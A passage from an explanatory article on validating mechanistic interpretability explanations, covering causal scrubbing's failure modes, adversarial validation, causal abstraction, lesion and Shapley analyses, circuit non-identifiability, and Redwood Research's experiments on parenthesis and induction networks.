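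Even this check can miss a change in the output. If the right total is 20, outputs of 18 and 22 have the same error. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix gave a similar example, in which a model has learned sin(x) but the correct answer in the evaluation data is always 0. A scrubbed model that computed cos(x) would have the same average squared error over a full cycle. The reader therefore suggested comparing the scrubbed output directly with the original output.

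A reply under Redwood Research's appendix gives a case that can pass this stricter comparison too. Suppose the model computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

using three components, and the hypothesis includes only one of the two positive ones. By default, causal scrubbing takes the other two from the same random input r if they feed the same node. They contribute sin(r) − sin(r) = 0, and the scrubbed output is exactly sin(x) on every input. With separate random inputs, r and s, they would contribute sin(r) − sin(s), and the outputs would no longer match.

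*Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists "metric sufficiency" as one assumption researchers make when they patch activations. They assume that their measure of behaviour reflects the causal property of interest. Cancellation breaks this assumption for average loss, and the three-component case shows that an explanation can be incomplete even when the outputs are identical.

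### The hash-guessing game

In the list task, the gains and losses were equal. Redwood Research constructed a game in which a false hypothesis makes the model look much better than it is. The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know". Half the inputs are in EASY mode and half in HARD mode, with these rewards:

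| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A random guess scores an average of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 in EASY mode and (10 − 20) / 2 = −5 in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, which scores an average of (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

According to the false hypothesis, the model outputs its usual guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half of these replacements are in EASY mode and half in HARD mode, so each row of the next table covers a quarter of the runs.

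| Original input | Replacement | What the model outputs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | EASY, with the same guess | The same guess | 0.5 |
| EASY | HARD, with that guess as its correct answer | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | HARD, with the same correct answer | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY, where the model guesses that answer | The correct answer | 10 |

The average is 0.25 for EASY inputs and 5 for HARD ones, so the overall scrubbed score is (0.25 + 5) / 2 = 2.625, more than ten times the original. The model did not have the correct answers in HARD mode. They came from the hypothesis, because the algorithm used them to choose the replacements.

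A researcher who expects the two scores to match would notice such a large increase. The increase is more dangerous when it offsets a loss caused by another error. If the hypothesis also left out a mechanism that contributes 2.375 points, the scrubbed score would be 0.25, and the hypothesis would appear to be exactly right.

### Correlated features, inhibition and noise

Redwood Research describes three more ways a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing. One involves features that always occur together in the dataset. If every French text has accented letters and no other text does, causal scrubbing will accept the hypothesis that a component detects French when it detects accents.

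Causal scrubbing can accept the wrong feature even when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose each feature is present in half the texts, and the two features agree on 98% of texts, with the disagreements split evenly. Scrubbing with the wrong feature then changes the component's output in only 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4%, of draws. Researchers who accept hypotheses that recover less than 100% of the loss could easily overlook the resulting drop. Adding texts where the features differ, such as French written without accents, would make the test more sensitive.

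Another problem comes from inhibition, where one part of a network suppresses another. A network may use a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, and have other components that suppress it. On a dataset where the rule always works, these inhibitory components only make performance worse. Redwood's example is the negative name movers, heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name in the indirect-object task. A hypothesis that ignores these heads replaces their activations with activations from other sentences, where they suppress other names, so the correct name's score goes up.

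For example, suppose a rule adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, an inhibitory component subtracts 1, and a second helpful component adds 1. The total is 3. If the hypothesis includes only the rule, and scrubbing removes the average effect of the other two, the total is still 3. These two effects cancel, so the researcher doesn't notice the second helpful component.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis because independent sampling can reduce noise. Suppose the model's output is the right answer plus an error n with mean 0 and variance 1, so its average squared error is 1. A researcher can rewrite n as n/2 + n/2 without changing the function. If the hypothesis treats both halves as unimportant and the algorithm draws them from separate inputs, the scrubbed output contains the average of two independent errors. The variance of that average is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so scrubbing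 halves the loss. In a real network, the error might be interference between variables stored in the same neuron.

### An adversary who adds details

Redwood Research suspects that no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation, so it proposes adversarial validation, in which an adversary adds details to a hypothesis to try to change its scrubbed score. Redwood credits the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

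The adversary adds details to the hypothesis by joining it with another one. The joined hypothesis allows a replacement only if both original hypotheses allow it. Equivalently, if the two interpretations have the same shape, each node of the joined interpretation holds a pair of values, one from each original interpretation.

In the hash-guessing game, the adversary can add the claim that the mode matters. Inputs can then only replace others of the same mode. The average scores are 0.5 for EASY and 0 for HARD, so the overall score drops from 2.625 to 0.25, which exposes the problem. But adding a missing detail doesn't necessarily remove a false one. The joined hypothesis still includes the false claim that the model knows the correct answer in HARD mode, and its score now matches the original model's exactly.

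Joining also exposes the false hypothesis in the exclusive-OR example. The adversary can add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. Inputs 01 and 11 then keep their original error of 1, while 00 and 10 still have an average error of 0.5, so the overall error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

An adversary can't expose the false hypothesis in the list task by adding details, because scrubbing preserves how often the last element is 1. Changes from 1 to −1 are still as common as changes from −1 to 1, so the errors of 0 and 4 still average 2. Commenters on the 2023 study discussed a harsher test that doesn't correspond to any joined hypothesis. In this test, the experimenter chooses the worst allowed replacement instead of a random one. If every −1 becomes 1 and every 1 stays the same, the average error rises to (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

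The adversary also can't expose a spare copy unless the hypothesis leaves out enough of the other copies. In the network that takes a majority vote among three copies, A, B and C, the hypothesis "A and B matter" scores 100%. Adding C can't change this, because A and B hold the right answer in every run and outvote C. The adversary would succeed against "only B matters", which scores 50% when A and C share a random input, because adding C raises the score to 100%.

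Redwood Research has no solution for cases where the adversary wants to rewrite the network's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. For example, one side might write a sum as (a + b) + c and the other as a + (b + c). The graphs then have different intermediate nodes, a + b and b + c, with no obvious way to pair their values. Redwood considers this a serious problem because such rewrites seem very important in practice. It reports that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

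### Causal abstraction and local consistency

Other tests compare a network with its interpretation more directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal abstraction as the strictest test, followed by locally consistent abstractions, with causal scrubbing the most permissive. The review cites *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) for locally consistent abstractions, but that comparison doesn't support the whole ranking.

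| Method | What the experimenter changes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Any set of nodes | Every node of the interpretation |
| Algorithm of Geiger and colleagues | Nodes that receive activations from other inputs | The final output |
| Locally consistent abstraction | The inputs to one node | That node's value, one step later |
| Causal scrubbing | Only what the interpretation treats as interchangeable | The average result before and after |

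Causal abstraction and locally consistent abstractions need an explicit rule that translates each activation into a value in the interpretation. The algorithm of Geiger and colleagues doesn't need this rule because it compares only final outputs, but this means that even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a valid causal abstraction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also notes that this measure doesn't fully implement causal abstraction.

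Jenner and colleagues find that any valid causal abstraction also passes the local test and the algorithm of Geiger and colleagues. This supports the top of the review's ranking. They think acceptance by any of the other methods doesn't guarantee acceptance by another, though they hadn't written out a formal counterexample for every pair.

Duplicate mechanisms show why causal scrubbing isn't always the most permissive test. In one example, a network averages the outputs of two copies of the same circuit. Suppose the copies, A and B, each hold the input bit, and the hypothesis includes only A. In an ordinary run, A and B are equal, so their average equals A. A local test that takes both values from the same input therefore accepts the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing gives B a random bit, which is wrong half the time. When it is wrong, the output is 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, so the average squared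 error rises from 0 to 0.125. The error with shuffled labels is 0.5, so the loss recovered is only 75%. Causal abstraction also rejects the hypothesis, because setting A to 0 when the input is 1 gives an output of 0.5, while the interpretation predicts 0.

The ranking holds in other cases. Causal scrubbing accepts an interpretation whose nodes pass on the whole input, while the other methods reject it. It can also miss errors that cancel, because it compares averages, whereas the others compare individual results. On the other hand, treeification allows causal scrubbing to mix more inputs. For example, if A feeds B and C, B feeds C and the output D, and C feeds D, there are three paths from A to D. In the ordinary graph, D can depend on at most two different inputs, one through B and one through C. Treeification gives each path its own input, so D can depend on three.

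Jenner and colleagues also show why these tests need to change several nodes at once. In their example, five copies of a circuit each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. In the false interpretation, two nodes check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, and one checks both. The interpretation's output is true if at least four of the five checks succeed.

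The interpretation gives the right answer for every number and correctly predicts the effect of changing any single node. In the network, changing one copy doesn't change the answer, because the other four determine it. In the interpretation, a number in the range passes all five checks, so one can fail without changing the answer. A number outside the range passes two, and passing a third wouldn't change the answer either. An experimenter who changes one node at a time will therefore always accept the false interpretation.

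Changing two nodes is enough to reject the interpretation. Suppose the input is 7 and the two "at least 5" nodes are given their values for the number 1. Only three checks still succeed, so the interpretation predicts "false", but three of the network's five copies still vote "true".

Causal scrubbing rejects this interpretation too. Jenner and colleagues work through the case where the dataset contains only 1, 7 and 18, in equal shares, so the network normally outputs "true" a third of the time. Scrubbed runs that start from 1 or 18 still always output "false". When a run starts from 7, the replacements are as follows:

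- The two "at least 5" nodes each receive 7 or 18, so each matching copy votes "true" half the time.
- The two "at most 10" nodes each receive 1 or 7, so each of these copies also votes "true" half the time.
- The node that checks both limits can only receive 7, so its copy always votes "true".

The network then needs at least two more "true" votes from the other four copies. This happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations. The scrubbed network therefore outputs "true" in 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48 of runs, or about 23%, compared with 33% before scrubbing.

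## Exhaustive tests on very small networks

The designer of a hand-built graph decides which channels carry the same information, but in a trained network this is a result of training, and nobody has a complete list of those channels. If the network is very small, an experimenter can block every subset of its channels in turn, and a computer can check every candidate explanation of a given form. If an exhaustive test still misses a channel, or accepts two explanations that contradict each other, the problem must lie in the test itself rather than in a limited search.

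### Lesions in a network that plays an arcade game

Neuroscientists used a small network to check how reliably lesions, which disable parts of a brain, show what those parts do. The network played the arcade game Space Invaders and had 19 neurons and 51 connections, which an evolutionary algorithm had selected. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

The researchers first blocked every neuron and every connection, one at a time, by setting its signals to zero. Blocking the connection from output neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage. This neuron selects the action "do nothing". But blocking the whole neuron, which cuts all 11 of its connections including this loop, had almost no effect.

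An input neuron has a harmful excitatory connection to neuron 0, and the loop cancels its effect by inhibiting neuron 0. Without the loop, neuron 0 eventually becomes more active than the other output neurons, and the player stops moving and shooting.

| Blocked | Neuron 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Quiet | Normal |
| Input connection | Quiet | Normal |
| Loop | Overactive | Much lower |
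| Both | Quiet | Normal |

If blocking the loop lowers performance by D points, the interaction effect is 0 − D − 0 = −D, because blocking the input connection as well undoes the damage. Blocking the input connection alone does nothing because the loop already cancels its effect, so single lesions don't reveal that effect.

To score elements from joint lesions, the researchers used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Start with every element blocked, unblock them one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score changes when element i is unblocked. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

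φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of elements, v is the score when only the listed elements work, R is an ordering of the elements, and S_R is the set of elements that come before i in that ordering.

In the majority vote among three copies, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% when the second copy is unblocked. Each copy is second in a third of the unblocking orders, so each gets a value of 0.5/3, or about 0.17, compared with 0 when its value is measured by blocking it alone.

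The same calculation identifies the harmful connection. Suppose the network scores 1 normally and 0 with only the loop removed. The loop adds nothing if it comes before the input connection and 1 if it comes after, so its value is 0.5. The input connection subtracts 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is −0.5. In the full network, the loop also had the highest value of any connection, and the input connection was the only one with a large negative value.

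The researchers tested only the single lesions exhaustively. The 19 neurons have 524,288 subsets and the 51 connections have about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, so they sampled 1,000 orders for each, which gave about 70,000 different combinations.

The researchers conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair for the harmful connection, but Shapley values don't describe the intact network either, because they average over networks that are missing, on average, half of the other elements. Neuron 0 also ranked as the most important neuron by Shapley value, which the researchers attribute to its loop. That explanation seems incomplete, because blocking the neuron removes both the loop and the connection that makes the loop necessary.

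Single lesions that lowered the score more also tended to cause larger changes in the correlations between neurons' activity. This second measure seemed to support the single-lesion ranking, but both measures came from the same lesions, so comparing them couldn't uncover anything those lesions missed.

### Counting the explanations that pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a search through explanations instead of lesions. The researchers trained small MLPs to compute logic functions such as exclusive OR. They then used two strategies to find explanations:

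- **Circuit first.** They removed everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the circuit if it still gave every right answer. They then looked for ways to label each of its neurons with a logic gate that fits the neuron's activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down a formula for the function and tried to match its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. A match, or mapping, passed if copying activations from one input's run into another's always changed the output as the formula predicts.

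One network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first search, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each. One formula computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them with AND. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then combines them with OR.

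In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can uniquely determine its parameters. By analogy, the researchers call explanations non-identifiable if two incompatible ones pass the same criteria. Explanations count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

This definition makes the counts large. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with unnecessary edges added.

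### One circuit with four readings

The researchers list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another network trained on exclusive OR. The circuit has two neurons in its second hidden layer, here called P and Q. In four of the interpretations, the neurons have these values:

| Inputs A and B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

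Q is always the opposite of P, so the two neurons carry the same information. The four interpretations differ only in how the output depends on P and Q. All four match every row above because the researchers checked interpretations only against activations from ordinary runs.

An intervention could distinguish them. Suppose we leave Q alone and give P its value from an input with the opposite answer. If activations were exactly 0 or 1, the output would be:

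| How the output uses P and Q | If it was 1 | If it was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It is the opposite of P | 0 | 1 |
| It copies Q | 1 | 0 |
| It is 1 if P is 0 and Q is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is 1 if P is 0 or Q is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each interpretation predicts a different pair of results. Much of the ambiguity in the circuit-first counts may therefore come from using a criterion without interventions on individual neurons. In a real network, the output could also mix these cases.

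The algorithm-first search, which does intervene, left far fewer explanations. For the same network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas for exclusive OR up to a certain depth. Four passed, with 12 mappings in total. The four are closely related, since two differ only in whether they call an intermediate value 0 or 1, and the other two add a redundant step. Where the network represents "A or B" is still ambiguous, because a perfect mapping can assign it to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer. In the network with 159 mappings, the two formulas were different algorithms, so interventions on individual steps don't always determine which algorithm a network uses.

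### Network size and training

The researchers repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

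Some of this growth occurs because larger networks have more subsets of connections. A network with two neurons per hidden layer has 10 connections and 1,024 subsets, while one with five has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. The counts therefore don't show that a larger share of candidates passes in bigger networks.

Training affected the counts but didn't remove the ambiguity:

- **More tasks.** Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations per function. The number fell up to four functions, with no clear change after that.
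- **Longer training.** Training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of mappings per algorithm.
- **Noisy inputs.** Adding noise during training cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But the interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations increased.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function had several explanations. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't enumerate all its circuits, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers.

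### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The researchers allow that there may be more than one right explanation. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, and several can do this equally well. In their example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

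They consider choosing the smallest circuit for those who do want a unique explanation, but doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different explanation. They find stricter criteria more promising. Causal abstraction, for example, requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. They also suggest testing explanations against several criteria at once, but accept that a unique answer may not always be achievable.

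The pragmatic view works as long as the explanations match on whatever someone wants to predict. All four interpretations of the circuit with P and Q perfectly predict the intact network's answers. But someone who wants to change the output by altering a single neuron needs to know whether to alter P or Q, and the interpretations differ on that. The two formulations of mechanics, by contrast, also make the same predictions about what happens when someone interferes with the system.

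### Many circuits for one task in larger models

Exhaustive enumeration is impossible in language models, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers kept this task fixed and varied how common the words were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran the ACDC search three times for each model and condition, with newly sampled words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

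Overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the pair, ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. At 0.37, two circuits of 1,000 edges each share about 540. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the variation had little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges found in any of three searches of the same band appeared in all three.

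These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. On words from another search of the same band, a circuit's accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on the words used to find it. Bayat Makou and colleagues also started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the added edges were almost as useful for the other bands.

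In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. This suggests that the circuits are overlapping parts of one mechanism rather than independent backups, because a complete backup outside the removed circuit would have let the model keep performing the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that they would have to block several circuits together to find out whether the models contain multiple independent routes.

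The evidence comes from one copying task and one family of models. The researchers also couldn't construct a version of the task that made the model use a different mechanism, so it's unclear how reliably their test would detect real specialisation.

### A retina model with 256 paths

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) assign a number to every path through a network. One of their networks predicts how cells in a mouse's retina respond to natural films. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so each output cell has 16 × 16 = 256 paths.

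The method decomposes the output and doesn't block anything. It gradually changes the input from a baseline, such as the film's average image, to the actual input. At each step it multiplies the derivatives along a path, then adds up the results:

C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) … (∂A₁/∂A₀)(∂A₀/∂α) dα

A₀ is the input, A_L is the output, the terms between them are the activations along the path, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the baseline and the actual input.

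A small example shows how this differs from blocking. Suppose a network computes a + b − ab and both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Each input has a direct path to the output and another through the product. With a baseline of zero, the direct paths contribute 1 each and the product paths −0.5 each. Blocking one product path raises the output from 1 to 2, so that path's effect is −1. If the other product path is already blocked, its effect is 0. The path's contribution of −0.5 is the average of these two effects and equals its Shapley value here. Liu and colleagues note that contributions and Shapley values can differ in general.

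In the retina model, positive and negative paths largely cancelled. Across 36 cells, the absolute values of the contributions added up to a median of 6.2 times the net output. A channel can therefore have a small net contribution even when strong paths run through it.

Liu and colleagues compared contributions with blocking in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They blocked each of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron while also blocking other neurons in 3,001 different combinations, and the contributions closely followed the effects of blocking. They didn't run this check on the retina model, so its 256 numbers don't show what blocking those paths would do.

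## Causal scrubbing applied to trained networks

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in 2022, it applied the method to two small transformers, a classifier for strings of parentheses and a two-layer language model. For each, the researchers started with an informal explanation of how the network worked, turned it into a formal hypothesis, and revised the hypothesis when it scored badly.

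### A network that checks parentheses

A string of parentheses is balanced if all its parentheses can be paired up, each opening one with a later closing one. "(())" is balanced, while "())(" is not, although it has two of each kind. The network takes strings of up to 40 parentheses. It has three layers with two attention heads each, which can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. On random strings, 26% of them balanced, it classifies 99.99% correctly and has a loss of 0.0003.

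According to Redwood's explanation, the network computes, for each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. A string is balanced if this share is exactly half at the first position and never above half at any later one. The string "())(" fails because the share is half at the first position but 100% at the last.

Head 0.0 (head 0 in the first layer, which is layer 0) computes the shares by averaging over the positions that follow. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn them into yes-or-no answers. Three heads then pass information directly to the output:

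- **Heads 1.0 and 2.0** check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one.
- **Head 2.1** checks that the share never rises above half.

Redwood Research divided the explanation into three claims. Claim 1 is that these three heads perform these checks and that nothing else that feeds directly into the output matters. Claim 2 is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 read only from the position of the first parenthesis, which holds the overall share computed by head 0.0 and the identity of that parenthesis. Claim 3 is that head 2.1 reads a separate yes-or-no answer from every position.

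| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 4.30. But a predictor that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of only about 0.57, or 87% on the same scale. The full hypothesis does worse. One of the researchers pointed this out after publication, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful because the scrubbed network stays very confident when it is wrong. The accuracy figures support this, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

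### Why detailed hypotheses score lower

Under claim 1 alone, a scrubbed run computes its activations from four inputs, one for each of the three heads and one for everything else. The full hypothesis combines up to 51. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 take four inputs each, because claim 2 splits what they read into parts that can come from different strings. Head 2.1 takes 42, one for each of the 40 parentheses and the start and end markers. One more input supplies the remaining terms. With more replacements, often several layers deep, a small error in the hypothesis has more chances to change the output.

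Head 2.1 is especially sensitive because one failure anywhere makes a string unbalanced. Suppose 2% of the positions that pass the check still carry some sign of failure. If each of 40 positions comes from a different string, the chance that at least one carries such a sign is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Something like this happened in the first test of claim 3, which recovered 77%. The scrubbed network classified most strings as unbalanced, and its loss on the balanced ones rose to 3.61.

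The researchers traced part of the problem to head 0.0, which gives some weight to the parentheses before each position as well as those after it. Adjusting the shares to account for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. The original and adjusted rules give the same final answer for every string, so only a test of the intermediate steps could tell them apart.

The researchers also observed that the loss for the full hypothesis, 1.22, is about the sum of 0.53 and 0.68, and described the losses as roughly additive. But that sum counts the 0.30 from claim 1 twice. Counting it once and adding 0.23 for claim 2 and 0.38 for claim 3 gives 0.91. The remaining 0.31, about three times its standard error, is an interaction between the two sets of replacements, which together raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

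Some parts of the hypothesis had little influence on the score. An early version of claim 1, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers, recovered 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93% and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The researchers noted that the 88% alone did not clearly show that anything was missing, because the two versions of the check agree on most strings.

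For claim 2, the researchers ran a control in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 received head 0.0's output from a random string. The score fell only from 88% to 84%. They took this as evidence that head 0.0 matters on these paths, which is fair, but it also means that most of the 88% doesn't depend on that part of the claim. One reason may be that the checks overlap. A string with too many opening parentheses fails both, so head 2.1 can reject it on its own.

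The researchers also ran a more specific test of how head 0.0 stores the share. They predicted its output from the share alone, as a point along one direction, then randomised the difference between the prediction and the real output. The score stayed at 88%. This is good evidence for the predicted direction, but not for the claim about which share the head computes. The previous test had already covered that claim.

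### When a more detailed hypothesis scores higher

In the first test of claim 3, all the information that head 2.1 received from a given position came from a single string. In a later set of experiments, the researchers split this information into the terms that earlier components had added to the residual stream, and drew some of the terms from different strings.

| Source of the information at each position | Loss recovered |
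|---|---|
| One string for all the terms | 77% |
| One string for layer 0's attention and the first two MLPs, and a random one for the rest | 81% |
| Separate strings for layer 0's attention and each MLP, and a random one for the rest | 84% |

The hypothesis in the last row did not score lowest, as expected of the one that makes the most claims, because correlations between the terms in this network were harming the scrubbed performance. Terms that all come from one string can carry the same false sign of failure, which head 2.1 picks up. If the terms come from different strings, the others can obscure a sign in one of them.

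The researchers concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate. A hypothesis that allows the terms to be drawn from separate strings also allows them to be drawn from the same string, and drawing them together recovers only 77%. The researchers proposed letting an adversary request that the terms be drawn together. The test had the same weakness in the constructed case where independent draws averaged out the noise, but here it occurred in a trained network during ordinary research.

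### Induction in a two-layer model

The second experiment concerned induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. For instance, a model that splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley" can complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" because "ley" followed "urs" earlier in the text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, published with the main post, examined this behaviour in a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The researchers identified two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, as induction heads from their attention patterns.

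The researchers evaluated the model on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer each time, so the hypothesis also had to explain what determines when the model uses it. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Scores in this experiment are the percentage of that 0.053 increase that is recovered. They can't be compared with the scores for the parenthesis network, because 0% here corresponds to replacing the two heads' outputs, while 0% there corresponds to shuffling the labels.

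In the standard account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on the token before that one, which a previous-token head in the first layer passes on. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
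| 1. Add the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Also leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Instead of 3, simplify three of those heads for the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

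The first addition accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so alter its representation in a predictable way. The researchers let the induction heads use this information but took the first-layer attention weights from the other text, which removed any link between those weights and the right answer. This addition gave the largest gain, 27 points overall, mostly through the queries.

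The second addition allows for matches on more than one token, such as "D" and "urs" together. It raised the joint score by another 14 points. The researchers tried various sets of positions and found that the last three were the smallest set that captured nearly all the effect.

The third version brought the score to 91%, but mostly because its hypothesis was weaker. It left the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads intact. Those three often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Since all the copies have the same embedding, the result should be nearly the same as attending to the current token only. The fourth version tests this by keeping the output the three heads would have if they attended only to the current token, and taking the error in that approximation from the other text. It scored 86%, which is the result Redwood gives in its main post, and the score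 for the queries was only a point lower than with the heads left intact.

The fifth version deals with positions where the previous-token head does something other than attend to the previous token, such as skipping over an apostrophe that takes up two tokens. The researchers listed several such cases, involving quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops. They then replaced the head's attention at each position with its attention at the same position in a different text where that position was of the same type, typical or atypical. They described this rule as clearly somewhat wrong, but it recovered three more points.

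Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the same standard account on a model of the same design. Their test scored 64.1% for the values, compared with 90% here. They compared losses text by text rather than on average, so some of the 90% may come from texts on which the replacements happened to lower the loss.

### How a low score leads to a missing route

The researchers could tell from the 35% score that information was reaching the induction heads by routes outside the standard account, but not which routes, because the test blocked all of them at once. The separate tests narrowed the search, since the queries fell 49 points short and the values only 10. The researchers then guessed particular routes into the queries and keys, opened them, and kept the ones that raised the score.

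The shortfalls also became easier to interpret as the hypothesis improved. For the standard account, the separate shortfalls add up to 80 points, but the joint shortfall is 65. For the fourth version, they add up to 15, and the joint shortfall is 14. Once each route carries only a small error, the interactions nearly disappear, so the remaining loss can be divided among the routes. Early in the search, it can't be divided this way because the gain from opening a route depends on which others are already open.

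In the parenthesis network, the researchers found a route missing from their hypothesis by replacing the activation at one position at a time and looking for patterns in the strings with a high loss. The marker at the end of the string carried information about the last parenthesis, and adding this to the hypothesis lowered the loss by about two standard errors. They also had early evidence that head 1.1, which the hypothesis leaves out, detects some strings that fail head 2.1's check and passes this information to head 2.0. On about half of the strings that failed only head 2.1's check, head 2.0 still pushed towards "unbalanced".

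Neither experiment shows much about heads that do the same job. Every version of claim 1 includes both heads 1.0 and 2.0, and the induction tests always treat heads 1.5 and 1.6 as a pair, so we don't know whether one head from either pair would be enough on its own.

### Later work

In 2022 Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to become a big part of its interpretability research, but it stopped doing that research a few months later. In a retrospective comment under Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris wrote that the method had mainly contributed negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop. Its scores had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described. He called the results of another attempt, on the indirect-object task, mediocre.

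Shlegeris also wrote that there hadn't been much follow-up. He thought this was because nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and he doubted that anyone would, so there was little use for a measure of faithfulness. Another commenter agreed that the work was a solid contribution but replied that there had been some later uses. Practical obstacles probably played a part too. The experiments ran on Redwood's in-house software, and someone replying under the post advised others to write their own version rather than use it. One reader wrote a small implementation over a weekend and had tried it on a single example.

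Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did something close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

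One of their circuits tracks how deeply a list is nested, and it resembles the parenthesis network. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a second head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

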